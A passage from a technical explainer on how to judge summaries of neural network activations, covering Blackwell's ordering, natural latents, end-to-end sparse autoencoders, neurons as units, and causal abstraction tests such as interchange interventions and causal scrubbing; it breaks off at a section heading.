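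In the 16-state example, the sum determines the yes/no class, so it is at least as useful as the class for every purpose. Neither the yes/no class nor *a* determines the other, and each does better than the other on one question in the table. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) describes Blackwell's ordering as quite demanding and unable to rank many pairs like this one, so it develops a more permissive ordering. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) explains that a summary's usefulness depends on both how much information it preserves and how much of that information is relevant to the decision.

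If a summary gives two activations h and h′ the same label, and both sometimes occur, a consumer that has to tell them apart will do worse with the summary than with the activation. A summary can therefore be best for every consumer only if the activation can be reconstructed from it, in which case the summary doesn't compress the activation.

One summary can still serve many consumers. If a consumer's payoff depends only on its action and the network's output, a label that identifies the output distribution is as good as the full activation, whatever the actions and payoffs are. This holds for a filter that blocks certain words and for a user who bets on the next word, but not for an auditor who asks how the model arrived at its output.

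Blackwell's result does not automatically extend to every restricted family of uses. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) represents each use by a function that gives the value of holding a particular belief. It proves that an ordering can be described both by value and by how to transform the information if and only if the ordering comes from a set of functions that is closed under taking the larger of any two at each belief. Roughly, if the family contains two decision problems, it must also contain the problem of choosing between them after seeing the summary.

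### Natural latents

Blackwell's theorem allows for every conceivable consumer, including one that uses the position of a single gas molecule. The researcher John Wentworth has proposed that real consumers are much more alike. According to his natural abstraction hypothesis, many different minds, including people and AI systems, learn roughly the same concepts from the same world. One reason is that most details of a system have no predictable effect far away, while a few facts can be inferred from many places. For example, any small patch of a rotating gear is enough to work out how fast the gear is turning, but not how one particular atom elsewhere in it is moving.

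Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn part of this idea into a theorem. They consider two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a "latent" Λ, which is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain them. A latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

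The temperature of a gas in equilibrium approximately satisfies both conditions. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to estimate it, and apart from sharing that temperature, the detailed states of two distant chunks are unrelated.

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, agree on how to divide the world into two parts, X₁ and X₂, and make the same predictions about them. Each explains the parts with a latent that satisfies mediation, but the two latents may be quite different. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is a function of every such latent Bob could use if and only if hers is natural.

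A natural latent is enough because Bob's latent must determine it. By redundancy, we can calculate Alice's latent from either X₁ or X₂ and get the same result. X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's latent, so the two results are too. Two quantities that are independent and always equal must be constant, so Alice's latent is constant once Bob's is fixed. Redundancy is also necessary. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone.

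The theorem also holds approximately. If someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times, the same side will usually come up more often in both rounds. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that, if every bias is equally likely beforehand, seeing one round leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the majority side in the other. Their bound then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves an average uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits about the majority side in a round.

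However, many systems have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be calculated from either part and the parts are independent given that quantity. Even when one exists, it may be useless to a particular consumer. In the 16-state example, a and b are independent, so the only natural latent over them is a constant, which provides no information to the consumer that tests whether a + b is at least 4. The theorem is therefore compatible with Blackwell's. Natural latents guarantee translation between models that explain what two parts of the world have in common. Whether most real consumers mainly need that shared information is an empirical question.

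A deterministic summary, which always gives the same activation the same label, can do as well as one that uses randomness, up to a constant factor. Lorell proved this in *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (2026). For any two finite observables, some deterministic label has a total error in the two conditions of at most 1,771 times that of the best latent of any kind. Lorell used language models to find the proof and a computer to check it, and other contributors soon reduced the constant to 96. That is still too large to be much use in practice. If the best latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, the bound guarantees only a deterministic label with an error of at most 0.96 bits. The constant cannot be lower than 1.948, and Lorell expects the true value to be between about 2 and 5.

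A stricter version of the claim, requiring the deterministic label to mediate at least as well as the random one, is false. A random label can contain X₁ some of the time and nothing otherwise, and no deterministic label can match the compromise this achieves between the conditions.

### Do the theorems support the hypothesis?

The main published critique of Wentworth's programme came before the 2025 theorem. The critics thought the hypothesis important and partly plausible, but argued that the mathematics gave little support to its central claims. The results at that time mostly concerned the limit of infinite distance, whereas most useful concepts apply at finite distances. For example, a gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away but not to someone in another galaxy. The theorems also didn't show that the shared information would be small enough to make a useful summary. Wentworth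 accepted both points. The error bounds for finite systems in the 2025 paper address the first, but the second remains because the two conditions don't limit how large a natural latent can be.

They disagreed more about the choice of variables. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of some point. Either particle's position reveals which side, so that information is redundant. But physicists can equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and then only the centre of mass reveals the side. Wentworth replied that the local structure of the universe strongly favours some choices of variables, since it makes no sense to mix the states of several distant patches of space into one variable. The critics remained doubtful, because describing many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it seems reasonable. The 2025 theorem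 does not settle this, since it assumes that the agents already agree on the variables.

The critics also pointed out that two systems can hold the same information in forms that are hard to translate, and Wentworth accepted this as a gap. They added that major experiments were still missing almost two years after Wentworth had announced a project to test the hypothesis. Wentworth had tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world, and had largely failed. A more local version of the calculation worked well on an image-generating network, but Wentworth had not written up either experiment.

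The dependence on the choice of variables is a practical problem for language models. The axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, so any redundancy between individual numbers in the vector is too. Token positions are a better division because the model keeps them separate. But redundancy across positions still isn't evidence that later computation uses the information, as Zahedi and colleagues found when they edited "Texas" at different positions in Gemma.

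## How are summaries learned from what later layers use?

Researchers usually obtain a summary by training a small model to compress each activation and then rebuild it. This training rewards the model for keeping whatever varies most, whether or not later layers use it.

Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates, h₁ with variance 100 and h₂ with variance 1, and the later layers use only h₂. A summary that keeps only h₁ has an FVE of 100/101, or about 99 per cent, but contains nothing the later layers use. Keeping only h₂ gives an FVE of about 1 per cent, but replacing the activation with this summary would leave the network's output unchanged.

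The KL divergence treats these errors differently. For a small reconstruction error δ, the divergence between the original prediction and the new one is approximately

½ δᵀFδ, where F = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

Here p is the list of output probabilities, and J is the matrix of derivatives of the output scores with respect to the activation. F determines how much weight an error in each direction gets. Squared error weights all directions equally, as if F were the identity matrix. In the example, F gives errors in h₁ zero weight.

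### Training on the network's output

An ordinary SAE computes feature strengths z from an activation h, and a reconstruction ĥ from z:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training then minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the feature strengths and λ sets how heavily the loss penalises them. TopK SAEs drop the second term and simply keep the K strongest features.

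In 2024 Dan Braun and colleagues introduced the end-to-end SAE, which replaces the reconstruction error with the damage to the output:

KL(p(h) ‖ p(ĥ)) + λ‖z‖₁

Here p(h) is the network's original output and p(ĥ) is its output when it continues from the reconstruction. The network's weights stay fixed, and the training signal passes back through the later layers to the SAE. In tests on GPT-2 small, ordinary SAEs needed more than twice as many active features per token as end-to-end SAEs to preserve the same amount of the model's performance. In an automated test, the end-to-end features were no harder to interpret.

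However, an end-to-end SAE can output a vector that later layers turn into the correct prediction through a different computation from the one they perform on the real activation. Braun and colleagues therefore tried a second version that also penalises squared errors in the activations of later layers. This version retained most of the improvement and kept the later computation closer to the original.

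End-to-end training takes a lot of compute because every step runs the rest of the language model. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) trains an SAE on reconstruction and adds the KL term only for a brief final stage, which removes a significant part of the extra prediction error with little additional compute.

*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead leaves the SAE unchanged and adjusts the language model. It adds small corrections to some of the model's weights and trains them to minimise the KL divergence between the original output and the output with the SAE inserted. According to IAIFI, an American institute for research on AI and physics, this took 15 million tokens of text and matched end-to-end SAEs with 130 times fewer backward passes through the language model. But because the method improves the match by changing the model, the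 SAE's features then describe what the adjusted model uses. Anyone studying the original model has to assume that the corrections, which affect at most 3 per cent of the parameters, did not change the mechanism in question.

Both approaches judge a summary by the final output. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, also ask whether the summary still works at the next layer. They train the features at each layer to predict the features at the following one, starting at the output and working backwards. At layer t, the loss is

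‖ẑ(t+1) − z(t+1)‖²

where z(t+1) is the sparse code of the real next activation and ẑ(t+1) is the code predicted from the features at layer t. This is close to an approximate version of Jenner's condition that each summary must determine the next. The last layer's features also have to reproduce the model's output, which rules out giving every activation the same code.

In eight language models, the largest of them Gemma-2-2B, Kaneko and colleagues' method produced features that corresponded more closely between neighbouring layers than those from other methods. They put little weight on this result because they trained the features to correspond, and rely more on experiments that change or remove features. They also warn that a feature that disappears during training was not necessarily irrelevant to the output. Their method takes about 1.5 times as long to train as an ordinary SAE and well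 under half as long as an end-to-end one.

### Measuring the damage in training compute

Researchers often report the quality of an SAE as "loss recovered":

1 − (L_SAE − L) / (L_zero − L)

L is the language model's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss with the SAE's reconstructions inserted, and L_zero is its loss when zeros replace the whole activation. Zeros in the middle of the residual stream ruin the model's predictions, so L_zero is very large and almost any SAE scores above 90 per cent.

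In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* on LessWrong, Bushnaq (2024) proposed a more revealing scale: the amount of training compute that would produce a model with the same loss as the one with the SAE inserted. Researchers can estimate this amount because they know roughly how a model's loss falls as training compute increases. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single layer usually left a model predicting text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Studying how features interact would require inserting SAEs at several layers, which could do more damage.

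An invented but realistic example shows how much the two scales can differ. Suppose a model's loss is 1.7 + 0.3 × C^(−0.15), where C is compute as a fraction of what the model actually received, so its normal loss, at C = 1, is 2.0. Suppose also that replacing the activation with zeros raises the loss to 12.

| Loss with the SAE inserted | Loss recovered | Equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.05 | 99.5% | 36% |
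| 2.1 | 99% | 15% |
| 2.2 | 98% | 3% |
| 2.5 | 95% | 0.1% |

The difference arises because small differences in loss separate good models. Bushnaq points out that an increase in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. A model also learns its most broadly useful features early, so an SAE that captured only a tenth of the features might raise the loss by a small fraction of a unit.

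Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on the GPT-4 SAE, basically agreed and called loss recovered "really quite wonky". He added that two things matter: reconstruction and explainability, meaning whether researchers can state necessary and sufficient conditions for a feature to be active.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, also thought the point was true but doubted that the conversion was practical, because finding the right scaling curve requires the losses of smaller models trained in the same way, which may not exist. Nanda normally reports the plain change in loss, and thought SAEs could be useful despite a large drop in equivalent compute. On this view, researchers should judge SAEs by how well they work for the tasks people want them for.

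The two positions apply to different uses of an SAE. If the SAE is meant to replace the activation in the network's own computation, losing nine-tenths of the equivalent compute is a serious failure. An auditor looking for a single feature may not care about the loss, provided the SAE contains that feature. Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved towards such practical uses. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, and that over the past year it has shifted to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

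### What one feature does in different contexts

A low loss can show that an SAE's features are adequate together, but people usually use them one at a time. They label a feature "France", see that it is active and conclude that the model is using the idea of France. They may also steer the model, which means strengthening the feature to push the model's answers toward France. Both uses work best if the feature has similar effects wherever it appears.

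Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this with a method they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. They take a context c in which feature j is active and run the later layers twice, once from the SAE's full reconstruction and once from the same reconstruction without feature j. The effect of removal is the difference between the output scores, or logits:

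Δ_j(c) = φ_c(D(z − z_j e_j)) − φ_c(D(z))

D is the SAE's decoder, z_j e_j is feature j's part of the code, and φ_c runs the rest of the network with the surrounding prompt fixed. Because both runs start from a reconstruction, the SAE's general inaccuracy does not count as an effect of the feature.

Removing feature j always moves the activation along the same line, by an amount that depends on how active the feature was. But the later layers are nonlinear and combine the activation with the rest of the prompt, so the effect on the output can point in any direction. Hoang and colleagues collect up to 64 effects for each feature, scale them to the same length and examine the shape they form. They start with the average similarity between pairs of effects, which is near 1 if the feature always pushes the output the same way. Otherwise, they check for a single line with effects in both directions,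 for a few distinct directions, and for a subspace with few dimensions that contains most of the variation. They classify effects that spread over many dimensions as diffuse. If the tests support none of these descriptions, they label the geometry "undefined".

They applied this to Gemma-2-2B with a standard ReLU SAE, a TopK SAE, and a Matryoshka SAE, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. Each SAE had about 65,000 features and was trained on the residual stream after layer 12.

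Hoang and colleagues distinguish two roles for features. A value-like feature carries fixed information, such as a link to a particular country. They took these features from a test in which editing features should change a city's country but not its language or continent. A pointer-like feature supports an operation whose result depends on the prompt, such as copying whichever word followed an earlier phrase. They looked for these in four tasks: copying, matching trigger words to labels, applying rules about invented categories, and translating words, which also needs stored vocabulary. To qualify, a feature had to be active on at least 90 per cent of a task's examples and across nearly all of its prompt families.

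Removing nine pointer-like features from the TopK SAE cut accuracy on the trigger-word task from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 93.6 per cent on average. But hardly any pointer-like features had a consistent effect on the output. The table gives the share of features with a consistent effect in each group. It counts a pointer-like feature once for each task it was selected for and leaves out value-like features with fewer than eight usable effects.

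| Shape of the effects | Pointer-like, all SAEs (239) | Value-like, ReLU (7,715) | Value-like, TopK (1,167) | Value-like, Matryoshka (1,750) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 1.3% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Low-dimensional | 1.3% | 14.0% | 36.3% | 30.3% |
| One line with both signs, or several directions | 0% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Diffuse | 31.0% | 24.1% | 23.7% | 25.8% |
| Undefined | 66.5% | 61.7% | 37.8% | 43.4% |

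Value-like features were much more likely to have effects with some simple structure, though that structure nearly always involved several directions. For example, removing a "France" feature might make "Japan" more likely in one sentence and change the likely language in another. A single fixed steering vector would describe the effect well only for features with one consistent direction, which were extremely rare in both groups.

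The groups differ partly because of how Hoang and colleagues chose them. A feature that is active in almost every copying example, whatever the word to be copied, can hardly favour any particular word. The results also cover only one layer of one small model, and nearly half of the value-like features had too few usable effects to classify. The finding that consistent directions are scarce is firmer, because it held for all three SAEs and both ways of choosing features.

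A summary can keep everything a consumer uses even when changing one of its variables has different effects in different states. In the 16-state example, where the consumer checks whether a + b is at least 4, changing b from 3 to 0 reverses the decision when a is 1, 2 or 3 but has no effect when a is 0. The pair (a, b) is still a perfect summary for this consumer. Similarly, a full SAE code might preserve everything that later layers use even if no single feature has a fixed effect on them. But a feature's label alone is not enough to infer what the feature does.

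### Equal performance, different features

If an SAE's features were the network's real units, two SAEs that preserved the network's behaviour equally well should find the same features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with others trained on 500 million. It covers four types of SAE and three language models, the largest being Qwen3-8B.

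With a tenth of the training data or less, the SAE's reconstructions preserved the language model's predictions almost as well as they did with all of the data, and single features identified chosen concepts about as accurately. Scores on other tests, such as changing one attribute of a city without changing the others, rose and fell with no consistent benefit from more data.

The features were far less reproducible than the SAEs' functional behaviour. Ghosh and colleagues paired the features of each smaller SAE with those of the full one, choosing the pairing that maximised the overall similarity of their directions. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2 per cent of features had a strict match after 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent after 50 million.

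They also proved that, as the amount of data grows, SAEs trained on a sample and on the whole set converge on the same features if training finds the best solution and only one set of features is best. It is doubtful that only one set is best. One dictionary might have a feature for "Austin", while another describes the same activations with "city" and "Texas". If both achieve the same loss, more data will not determine which one training finds. The measured 29 per cent match does not show whether this is the problem, because the match was still improving. A 100 per cent match is unlikely in any case, since earlier work cited by Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on identical data learn substantially different features if they start from different random weights.

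Good scores can be even weaker evidence than this suggests. Hoang and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which SAEs with random, frozen encoders and decoders did about as well as fully trained ones at causal editing and at finding concepts. Ghosh and colleagues found that deliberately varied training data produced features with better automated descriptions in 79 per cent of comparisons, while random samples gave better reconstructions. An SAE chosen by one of these measures could easily be worse by the other.

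### Starting from the weights

An SAE learns only from activations, so it may learn patterns in the text that the network doesn't use. Parameter decomposition starts from the weights. In the two-coordinate example, the next layer's weights on h₁ are all zero, so decomposing that layer's weights yields no component for h₁, however much h₁ varies.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition in January 2025. It writes the network's entire set of weights as a sum of components:

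θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It keeps the few that contribute most, runs the network with those alone and penalises any change in the output. Another penalty favours simple components, which use few directions in each weight matrix. After training, each input has a short list of the components the network needs to process it. This list can give more information than a label based only on the output, such as "about to say Austin", because the network may need different components for two prompts with the same output.

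The method recovered the known mechanisms of small artificial networks, but it was expensive and sensitive to its settings. Its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, splits each weight matrix into pieces of the simplest possible kind:

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Each piece reads one direction, v_c, and writes another, u_c. For each input, a small extra network estimates each piece's importance as a number g_c between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each piece by a random number between g_c and 1 and requires the output to stay the same. If g_c is 0, the output must not change whether the piece is present, absent or partly removed, even while the other unimportant pieces change at random. This is a strict version of the rule that a summary may drop only what makes no difference.

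*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq et al., 2026), published in May by the interpretability company Goodfire, has since applied the approach to language models with a newer method called VPD. Linsefors (2026) notes in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that VPD found fewer active pieces in the MLPs than the MLPs have neurons. If the MLPs held many more mechanisms than neurons, one would expect more pieces than neurons. However, the count could also be low because VPD missed rarely used mechanisms.

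Weights are not automatically easier to read than activations. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains that even a perfect set of features would have to pass information through a residual stream with too few dimensions, so two unrelated features can have a large weight between them that serves no purpose. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many such weights connected features that were never active together across millions of tokens. This is a reason to test components on real inputs, as parameter decomposition does, before treating a large weight as part of a mechanism.

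### Are neurons already usable units?

The simplest alternative is to use the units that the network already has. Each neuron in an MLP computes one number from the residual stream and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the stream. Unlike the axes of the residual stream, these units are not arbitrary, because the MLP applies a nonlinear function to them and rotating their coordinates would change the computation.

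Most researchers gave up on neurons because so many appeared polysemantic. In 2023 an Anthropic study gave the median neuron of a small model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who helped produce some of this evidence and started the OpenAI project, argues in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Goodfire, October 2026) that the field misread it.

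The essay reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90 per cent of these "poles" had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to the way neurons grow during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result would think the neuron combined unrelated things.

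Cammarata also reinterprets a famous circuit in an image model, in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata found that no later neuron uses that combination, although researchers had thought the network was storing the car there for later neurons to recover. According to *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), the essay also reports that SAEs mostly found copies of existing neurons. If this is true generally, much of the work of training dictionaries has been unnecessary.

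The 90 per cent figure is rough, since Cammarata says it depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations the auditor includes. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activations to zero at each token, the model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent.

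Bushnaq's argument about compute also applies to neurons. On the invented curve used earlier, a 2.9 per cent rise from a loss of 2.0 would be equivalent to training with about 69 per cent less compute. The real figure for Qwen would be different, but "modest" rises in loss need the same scrutiny for neurons as for SAEs. The comparison does put neurons at a disadvantage, because Tigges and colleagues removed activations throughout the network, whereas the usual figures for SAEs come from a single layer.

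They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested whether it could predict the neuron's behaviour. A judge model with the description could tell text that activates the neuron from random text 95 per cent of the time. This is a fairly easy test, because random text seldom comes close to a neuron's subject. In a harder test, they removed the neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This undid 73 per cent of the repairable damage.

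Despite such results, neurons may not be a good summary. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. The largest has 62 layers, so it needs about 4,600 neurons per layer, which hardly compresses the activation because its residual stream vector has only 5,376 numbers. inneratom-ai also found that the model studied by Goodfire needs 12 per cent of its active neurons when the count includes an expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched.

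These counts concern everything the model does at a token, and explaining one answer may need far less. inneratom-ai credits the research group Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be both sparse and faithful to the model. Whether a neuron seems polysemantic may also depend on whether one looks at its inputs or its effects. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that responds both to questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to questions about the author of a Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to say "John". In the paper's sample, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer.

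This criterion is close to equivalence by use, since it groups a neuron's activations by what they contribute to the output. There are still reasons to use a dictionary, however. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Turner and colleagues still hold that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on context, and that dictionary learning addresses this.

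Linsefors takes a position between the two camps, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons. Linsefors's reasons are that superposition everywhere would create too much interference and that the residual stream needs compression much more. If so, neurons could be good units for describing what each MLP adds, but they would not give a short description of the resulting residual stream vector. That vector is the sum of contributions from every earlier MLP and attention step, and a later layer receives only this sum, with no record of which neurons produced it.

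## How is a summary tested by swapping activations between inputs?

A label on a feature or neuron is a claim about what later layers do with it. Removing the feature or neuron and looking for damage is a weak test of that claim, because damage is consistent with many different labels. Swapping activations between inputs is a stricter test because it checks for a specific change in the output. For example, if a location in a network holds the sum of two digits, copying in the activation from an input with a different sum should change the output by exactly the difference between the two sums.

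### Causal abstraction

The theory behind such tests, causal abstraction, compares two causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the others. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are all the numbers it computes, and a three-line algorithm is a much smaller causal model. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines when the algorithm is a faithful simplification of the network.

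The definition requires an alignment, which matches each of the algorithm's variables to a group of the network's variables and ignores the network's other variables. For each group, an alignment map gives the value of the algorithm's variable that each activation corresponds to. Activations that map to the same value form an equivalence class.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a small example in which one high-level variable represents whether two input bits, x₁ and x₂, are equal. Two hidden units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Their values are (0, 0) if the bits are equal, and (1, 0) or (0, 1) if they differ. The alignment map labels (0, 0) "equal" and the other two "different". The next layer uses only the sum of the two units, so merging (1, 0) and (0, 1) loses nothing the network needs.

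The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening and then summarising gives the same result as summarising and then intervening:

τ(L_i(x)) = H_ω(i)(τ(x))

Here L_i(x) is everything the network L computes on input x under intervention i, and H is the algorithm. The function τ applies the alignment maps, and ω translates the intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. This is Jenner's condition with interventions in place of computational steps.

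An arbitrary vector placed in a hidden layer usually has no high-level meaning, so researchers mostly use values that occur on real inputs. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats tests with this restriction as a separate category. In an interchange intervention, researchers run the network on one input, the base, but replace part of its activation with the value it would have on another input, the source. The high-level meaning of that value is whatever the algorithm computes on the source. If two sources produce the same activation but different high-level values, no alignment map can exist and the hypothesis is false.

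### One swap in a network that adds

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* explains the method with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y, stores the sum at a location L₁, and then adds z.

The base input is (1, 2, 3), with the answer 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 6). In the algorithm, replacing the intermediate sum 1 + 2 with 4 + 5 and keeping z = 3 gives 12. To test the network, an experimenter runs it on (4, 5, 6) and records the activation at L₁, then runs it on (1, 2, 3), replaces the activation at L₁ with the recorded one, and runs the later layers.

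If the output is 12, the hypothesis has passed this test. An output of 6 would mean that the swap had no effect, and 15 would suggest that L₁ held the source's complete answer. An output of 9 would fit a location that held only the first digit (4 + 2 + 3) or only the second (1 + 5 + 3). One swap is therefore not enough to establish what L₁ holds. For the hypothesis to hold, the result must be right for every pair of base and source, and 1,000 possible inputs give a million pairs.

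Few hypotheses about trained networks pass every time, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps whose result the high-level model predicts correctly. As an invented example, suppose a network always adds correctly but stores x + y at L₁ only up to 16. Any excess reaches the output by another route. Five swaps at L₁ might give these results:

| Base | Source | Predicted output | Actual output | Correct? |
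|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | 9 + 3 = 12 | 12 | yes |
| (4, 5, 6) | (1, 2, 3) | 3 + 6 = 9 | 9 | yes |
| (1, 2, 3) | (0, 3, 8) | 3 + 3 = 6 | 6 | yes |
| (1, 2, 3) | (9, 9, 0) | 18 + 3 = 21 | 19 | no |
| (7, 0, 2) | (8, 8, 1) | 16 + 2 = 18 | 18 | yes |

The IIA is 4/5, or 80 per cent. The fourth swap fails because L₁ supplies only 16 of the source's 18, and the swap does not alter the route that carries the other 2. Over all million combinations, the IIA would be 94.1 per cent, so the score depends on which swaps the experimenter samples. Every failure involves an input whose first two digits add up to 17 or 18, but a reader cannot tell this from either figure.

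### Swaps that should change nothing

In the third swap, both inputs have x + y = 3. The hypothesis puts their activations at L₁ in the same class, so it predicts that the output will stay the same. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is based on swaps like this. Causal scrubbing is the most direct test of equivalence classes. It replaces an activation with one from a random input that is equivalent under the hypothesis, and checks whether the network's behaviour stays the same.

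In the post's example, a network receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, unit A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, unit B does the same for the second, unit D combines the two checks, and unit C is irrelevant. When the input is (5, 6, 7), the test can replace A's activation with its value on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. It can replace C's activation with its value on any input. The algorithm works backwards from the output and, in a single run, makes every kind of replacement that the hypothesis allows. In one of Redwood's experiments, a single run combined activations from up to 51 inputs.

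Redwood takes replacement activations from real inputs because setting an activation to zero, or to its average, can put the network in a state it never normally enters. Using an activation from a random input keeps the values in their usual range and breaks only their connection with the current input.

Redwood first tested a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. On Redwood's scale, 100 per cent is the network's normal loss and 0 per cent is the loss with shuffled labels. Two partial versions of the hypothesis scored 88 and 84 per cent, and the full version scored 72 per cent. The full version was more specific, so it permitted more replacements and could fail in more ways.

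The second test concerned induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated phrase by finding what followed it earlier. The simple account of how they work recovered 35 per cent of a two-layer model's performance. When Redwood revised the account, for example by letting the heads match three tokens in a row instead of one, the score rose to 86 per cent.

Passing causal scrubbing is evidence that a summary's classes are fine enough, but only swaps between classes can test whether the differences between them matter. A hypothesis that put every input in its own class would pass automatically, since it would allow no swaps. The method also cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, because they produce the same classes. It allows swaps only between inputs with exactly equal values, so a hypothesis about a continuous quantity may allow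 hardly any.

Some of the authors became much less enthusiastic. One wrote a few months later that they were "pretty confused" about how to interpret the scores. In another comment, Buck Shlegeris, a member of the team, described the work's main contribution as negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability research. Shlegeris doubts that anyone can produce very faithful explanations of realistic models and would rather judge methods by how well they perform practical tasks. Another commenter replied that researchers had since used scrubbing with some success on toy models, and that an explanation of how small networks do modular arithmetic had held up well.

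### Finding a direction to swap

The adder example assumed that we knew where to look for the sum. In a trained network, a variable may not occupy any particular neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes "p and q", where p and q are each 0 or 1. Its two hidden units contain the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

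h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q, h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8, which happens only when p and q are both 1.

Suppose we guess that h₁ represents p. We take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, so the swap should change p to 1 and the answer to "true". But the source's h₁ is 0.60 and the base's h₂ is 0.94. They add up to only 1.54, so the network still answers "false". No single neuron holds p. It is the component of the activation along the direction v = (0.94, 0.34), and we can swap that component alone:

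h′ = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

This gives (0.60, 1.28), which adds up to 1.88, and the network answers "true" as predicted.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such directions. It rotates the base and source activations with a matrix R, swaps the first k coordinates and rotates the result back. It uses gradient descent to adjust R so that the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction as often as possible. The network and the algorithm stay fixed. The researcher must choose the layer and k.

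Geiger, Wu and colleagues first applied DAS to a small network that receives two pairs of objects and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. They hypothesised that the network computes whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. DAS found directions that gave an IIA of 100 per cent on the training swaps. A search through groups of neurons reached only 60 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent by chance.

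They also fine-tuned the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs from it by a single word. DAS found directions for "the first word entails the second", as "taxi" entails "car", again with an IIA of 100 per cent. A second search inside those directions found a part that behaved like the identity of the first word, with an IIA of up to 98 per cent. The location seems to have held both words, and later layers could compute the relation from them. The label "entails" was therefore adequate for predicting the output but described poorly what the network had stored. In the matching task, the same kind of search for an object's identity scored about 51 per cent, so there the network had reduced the pair to "same" or "different".

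### A price check in Alpaca

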